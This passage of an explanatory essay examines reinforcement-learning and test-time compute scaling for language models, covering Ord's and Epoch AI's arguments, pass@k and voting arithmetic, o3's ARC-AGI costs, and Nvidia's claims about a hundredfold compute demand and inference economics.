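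*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), made successful predictions over a much longer range, up to 100 times the compute, but for small game-playing agents rather than language models. Average game scores were hard to predict, but ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use, rose by 220 to 240 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The paper nonetheless argues against the idea that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. How predictable RL looks depends heavily on the task and the measure.

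Tan and colleagues raised another problem for a general law. Their models improved on mathematics tests of all levels but gained very little in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Pretraining lowers loss across a very wide range of text, whereas a curve for mathematics RL predicts progress in mathematics. A developer who wants progress in other fields may need new tasks and another training run for each. Reusing problems can partly make up for a shortage of them. With the total amount of training held constant, Tan's team found that reusing the same problems 25 times did little harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit, learning the training problems too specifically.

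### RL's share of compute

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek's paper on the two models was the first comprehensive account of how to build a strong reasoning model mainly through RL. The method didn't need a separate model to grade the attempts.

The share is smaller when measured in arithmetic operations instead of chip time. Most of the work in RL is generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. In Khatri's standard runs, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated attempts. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the middle of both ranges, an hour of RL performs half as many operations as an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's share would be about 2%. Chip time matters more for Nvidia's sales, since a customer needs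 the GPU whether or not it runs at full speed.

Companies quickly increased the compute they used for RL. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar jump in July 2025. Its *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

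In 2026, post-training used more compute than pretraining in at least two models, both from Cursor. The marketing firm Digital Applied reported that this was true of Composer 1.5 and its base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites a company graphic that attributes about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's further training and RL. That would be almost six times the compute used for the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both figures are secondhand, and the second does not separate RL from the other training. Cursor also had an unusual reason to focus on post-training, because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining and released the model openly.

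### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

These increases added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argued that this was about to change. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5.

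Ord also argued that each step up in RL compute brings little improvement. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute and against test-time compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each seemed to span a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL's line was half as steep, so the same 60-point gain would need twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as OpenAI increased RL compute 10,000-fold between early o1 and o3.

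A plausible cause of the poor return is that this kind of RL gives a model feedback only once per attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, while pretraining gives it feedback on every token. Ord puts the information gained per operation at less than a ten-thousandth of that in pretraining. By Ord's rough estimate, matching the improvement between two GPT generations would take a million times as much RL compute.

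Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better methods can make the line steeper. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL while RL was a small part of the budget.

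Epoch AI is right that the 10,000-fold figure is fragile. If better methods doubled the slope, the same gain would take only 100 times the compute. Cursor is working on the weak feedback by inserting hints at the point in a long attempt where the model went wrong. But Ord's point about cost still holds. For a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining, even a hundredfold increase in RL would multiply the total cost of training by about 50. RL can keep improving models after that, but the gains will have to come more from better methods and tasks, as many of the gains in pretraining already do.

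### Whether RL adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Given 16 attempts, it will succeed at least once 81% of the time. If RL raises its success rate to 90%, the single-attempt score rises by 80 percentage points, but pass@16 rises only from 81% to nearly 100%. And if the base model never solves a problem, RL has no successful attempt to reinforce.

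In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this view. They trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of each kind of training. As they repeated RL on the same 100,000 examples, single-attempt accuracy rose until around 8 to 16 epochs, but pass@16 fell sharply after the fourth epoch. They concluded that RL "primarily sharpens confidence in already-correct outputs".

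Their other results are less negative. Pass@16 rose after RL in every case, including from 47.6% to 58.4% on mathematics for a 4-billion-parameter model. The later fall may therefore come from repeating a limited set of problems too often, which a company with many new tasks can avoid.

Nvidia researchers answered the objection in a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL. As Khatri and colleagues summarize it, the Nvidia team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, with safeguards to keep the long run stable. The model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivaled larger models on some benchmarks. Nvidia has an interest in this result, and a model that small has more left to learn than a leading one. Still, the paper shows that results from a short RL run can understate what a long one achieves.

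The distinction also matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will complete ten steps in a row about once in ten billion attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about one time in three. Such a gain in reliability is, in practice, a new ability. Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's argument, but argues that RL has let models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute.

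### How pretraining limits RL

The results of post-training depend heavily on pretraining, although Huang describes post-training as a separate way to improve AI. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.7% on mathematics after reinforcement learning (RL) when pretrained on 80 billion tokens, and 27.8% when pretrained on 160 billion. RL added only 4 to 6 points in each case, so most of the gap between the two scores existed before RL. Without extra pretraining on mathematical text, RL could leave a model worse than fine-tuning alone did.

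More pretraining eventually stopped helping much. For the 1-billion-parameter model, going from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens raised the score after RL only from 18.0% to 20.1%. Qi and colleagues estimated that the gains level off at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found no such limit in chess models trained first on human play and then with RL. Longer pretraining kept improving their pass@k when k was large. The two studies used small models and very different tasks, so neither settles how a leading company should divide its compute between pretraining and RL.

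Cursor's experience suggests that both pretraining and RL are still worth the compute. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush wrote that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. Cursor put most of Composer 2.5's compute into further training of another developer's model, but in May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

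## Test-time compute: gains from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning taught models to write long chains of reasoning, and Nvidia's test-time law concerns what they gain from writing more. The two main ways to spend extra compute on a question are to let the model reason for longer before it answers and to have it make many attempts and then choose one. Briski also lists search, which combines the two by exploring a tree of partial solutions.

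### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A given model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a question only by producing more tokens. The written steps also store intermediate results and give the model a chance to catch its own mistakes. Raschka (2026) gives the example of a hiker who walks 12 miles north, 5 east and 12 south. Adding the distances gives 29 miles, but a reasoning model can revise that answer, cancel the north and south legs, and conclude that the hiker is 5 miles from the start. Raschka also reproduces OpenAI's chart for its gpt-oss models, in which accuracy rises with answer length. The length axis runs from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens in doublings, so each equal step along it adds twice as many tokens as the one before.

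The gain from repeated attempts follows from simple probability. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. It needs 14 attempts for an even chance. If its chance per attempt is only 0.1%, it needs almost 700, and if it can't solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found large gains from repeated attempts on real software problems. An open model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and produced at least one correct solution for 56% with 250 attempts each.

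A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. A program's tests or a proof checker can do this with little compute, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Even a good checker can let through many wrong answers. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts do not change that proportion.

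Majority voting needs no checker because the system returns the most common answer. But it works only when the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches about 75% accuracy with 11 votes and 98% with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 25% with 11 votes and 2% with 101. Brown and colleagues found that voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

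### The results behind the test-time law

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which included the two charts that Ord later analyzed. One showed o1's AIME score rising with test-time compute. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o had averaged 12%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came with a single attempt, and repeated attempts added the last 19 points using up to 1,000 times the compute.

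A month earlier, Snell and colleagues (2024) had asked whether test-time compute could replace pretraining compute, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a Google model competition mathematics problems and let it either revise its answer several times or search among many candidates using a model trained to check them. Revision suited easier problems, while harder ones needed a wider search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-n sampling with about a quarter of the compute.

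They then compared the model with one about 14 times as large, giving each the same total compute. The smaller model with more test-time compute did better on easy and medium problems if it had few questions to answer relative to its amount of pretraining. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, or when there were many questions to answer. So pretraining and test-time compute are partly interchangeable, but test-time compute can't make up for everything a model failed to learn.

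OpenAI gave the most dramatic demonstration in December 2024 with a preview of o3. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, tested o3 at two settings:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens for 100 puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 33 million | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |

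The higher setting used 172 times as much compute as the lower one and made about half as many errors. Each attempt took about 55,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize later estimated the cost of the higher setting at about $4,500 a puzzle, which would put the lower one at about $26.

That version of the benchmark is now effectively solved. ARC Prize reported 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle in December 2025, and 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 52 cents in February 2026. The cost per puzzle had fallen more than 8,000-fold in 14 months, while the score rose. Some of that improvement is probably specific to the benchmark, since developers have had a strong incentive to train on similar puzzles, and OpenAI had already trained o3 on most of the public ones. Still, o3's cost was a poor guide to what the same ability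 would cost a year later. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions.

### Where extra reasoning fails

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presented tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one task, the model must count the fruits held by a person who has an apple and an orange, but the question also includes irrelevant probabilities. With longer reasoning, some models used these numbers in their answers. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The researchers designed the tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

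Models that answer questions about sound had a more general version of the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer, and the accuracy of a model trained with standard RL fluctuated with no clear benefit. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer fixed this, which shows that the failure came from the training. But the best version, which scored 77.1%, reasoned for only about 35 to 40 tokens, so the fix did not create much need for extra compute.

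*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) found that models made less consistent mistakes the longer they reasoned. Voting across attempts can often correct inconsistent mistakes, so developers may sometimes get better results by splitting a fixed compute budget among several shorter attempts.

More reasoning also can't recover information that the model never took in, such as a detail it misread in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

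At the other extreme, long reasoning now produces results that no short answer could. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, roughly what o3 would have cost on 22 ARC-AGI puzzles at the higher setting. Cryptography is a good case for test-time compute because experts can check an attack like this. But a single success doesn't show how the chance of a discovery rises with spending, and that curve would be much harder to measure than one for exam scores.

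### Huang's hundredfold increase

At GTC 2025, Huang said AI needed "easily 100 times more" computation than people had expected, partly because of test-time compute. He said a model might reach that figure by producing 100 times as many tokens, or by producing ten times as many ten times as fast so that users would not lose patience ("10 times tokens, 10 times faster", according to Rev).

Generating ten times as many tokens with the same model takes about ten times as many operations. Generating them ten times as fast means doing those same operations in a tenth of the time, so multiplying the two factors to get a hundredfold increase in compute is wrong. The multiplication can be right only for the number of chips, and only if fast generation makes each chip about a tenth as productive.

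That can happen because of batching, in which a chip serves many users at once. To produce a token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve the whole batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives a formula for the last layer of a model, in which the cost per token falls in proportion to the batch size until arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit. But the chip must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, so every additional user slows the others.

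Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, that each user's record adds 0.1 milliseconds, and that arithmetic is never the limit:

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 ms | 10 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
| 2 | 10.2 ms | 98 | 196 |

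Going from 900 users to 10 makes the service nine times as fast and cuts total output to a tenth, which is about what Huang's argument requires. But a fivefold speedup reduces output by less than half. The loss depends on the service's starting speed and how fast it needs to be. Real systems can also spread a model over more chips, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models how network delays limit that approach too.

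Huang's figures show that generating tokens faster for each user can greatly reduce total throughput. He said that a megawatt of Hopper chips could produce about 2.5 million tokens per second with very large batches, but only 100,000 when each user received 100 tokens per second, a 25-fold difference. NVIDIA's (2025) slides show Blackwell systems with batches of 3,072 at the slow end of per-user speed and 2 at the fast end.

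*GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025), an attendee's account of the conference, calls both of Huang's tenfold factors "completely made up". This is too harsh on the first, since reasoning models often write ten times as much as older ones, but fair to the second, because Huang gave no measurement of what speed users want. Speed matters less in a 60-hour search for a cryptographic attack than it does to someone waiting in a chat window, and long jobs like that search account for some of the heaviest use of test-time compute.

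Even if the hundredfold figure is right, reasoning need not take a hundred times as many chips, because newer chips produce more. Nvidia's closing slide put "Reasoning 100X One-Shot" directly above "Blackwell 40X Hopper". If both are accurate, a reasoning answer on Blackwell would need only 2.5 times the electricity of a direct answer on Hopper. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt data center holds 45,000 Hopper processors or 85,000 Blackwell ones, so each Blackwell processor would produce about 21 times as much as a Hopper one, and the reasoning answer would need about five times as many processors. Lockwood argues that the 40-fold figure overstates the gain in output because it also includes the gain in speed for each user.

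NVIDIA's later page *Walk me through the infrastructure economics of running reasoning models* (2026) gives smaller figures for both. It puts the increase in cost per question at "an order of magnitude", or about ten times, and Blackwell's output per megawatt at ten times Hopper's. On those figures, Blackwell's greater efficiency roughly offsets the extra electricity that reasoning needs.

### The wedding-table demonstration

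Huang also showed two models arranging the seating at a wedding with feuding relatives. An older model answered in 439 tokens and got it wrong, while DeepSeek's R1 got it right after about 8,600. According to IN2P3's *Keynote* (2025), notes from a French physics institute, Nvidia said R1 used 20 times the tokens and 150 times the compute.

The token count is right, at 19.6 times, but the compute figure is hard to reproduce. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. The older model was from Meta's Llama family. If it was Llama 3.3, which Nvidia used for comparison elsewhere in its slides, it used all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 37 billion per token.

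| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 439 | 61 trillion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 8,600 | 636 trillion |

By this estimate, R1's answer took about ten times as much compute, not 150 times. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, but for an answer of this length, that work could not add nearly enough to make up the remaining factor of 15. Huang explained the difference by saying that R1 was "more complex". R1 is larger, but it does about half as much arithmetic per token.

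Nvidia may have counted all of R1's parameters, which would give a ratio of about 190, too high but much closer to 150. Or it may have measured chip time. A batch of users will together need most of R1's experts, so the chips have to hold and read far more of the model than any one token uses, and fast service would add the batching penalty. Both would be reasonable measures of the hardware R1 needs, but not of compute in the sense of operations performed.

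Other versions of the comparison give different multiples. Conference slides that _ksasaki (2025) presented compare 100 tokens for an ordinary answer with about 10,000 for a reasoning answer and label the difference "100X cost". The multiple depends heavily on which short and long answers Nvidia chose.

At GTC 2026, Huang made a larger claim. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he said that the computation needed for AI's work had risen 10,000-fold in two years and usage perhaps 100-fold, so demand had risen a million-fold. He described this as "the feeling that we all have". At most, the figure is an estimate of what customers would use if computation were free, because the computation actually performed can't have grown that much. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose about three and a half times in the two years to January 2026, from about $18 billion to about $62 billion,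 so each dollar would have had to buy almost 300,000 times as much computation.

### Who pays, and how quickly costs fall

A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, but test-time compute costs money with every question. Pretraining a model like Chinchilla takes as many operations as generating 4.2 trillion tokens. A service that handled 100 million questions a day would use that much compute in 84 days if its answers were 500 tokens long, and in a little over eight days if they were 5,000 tokens long.

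This is why the test-time law appeals to chip sellers, whose sales would continue for as long as people use the model. It also gives developers a strong reason to economize. Spending $100,000 on one important question can be sensible, but for a question that millions of people ask, training a model to answer briefly is cheaper.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall. The average rate would give a fall of at most about 47-fold over the same period.

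The usual reply is that people use more of something as it gets cheaper. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) cite Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. They argue that lower costs will make reasoning models and agents affordable for many more tasks, and that demand for intelligence "grows to infinity" as models improve and get cheaper.

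Total use will almost certainly rise, but total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If a task becomes 13 times cheaper and people do it ten times as often, they spend less on it than before. Patel and colleagues cite Nvidia's 20-fold and 150-fold figures as support for the paradox, but those figures compare two answers to one question and don't measure how customers respond to a lower price. A better argument is that buyers usually move on within a year to stronger models and harder tasks, for which the 13-fold price decline has only just begun.

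Reported growth in token usage varies widely. Microsoft processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier, according to Tunguz (2025), an investor's blog. Google said that its monthly total rose almost 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion in April 2024 to 480 trillion a year later, and passed 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. Microsoft's usage grew more slowly than costs fell by Epoch AI's measure, while Google's grew much faster. Neither company's figures measure compute, because a token from a small model that summarizes search results counts the same as one from a large model working on a proof.
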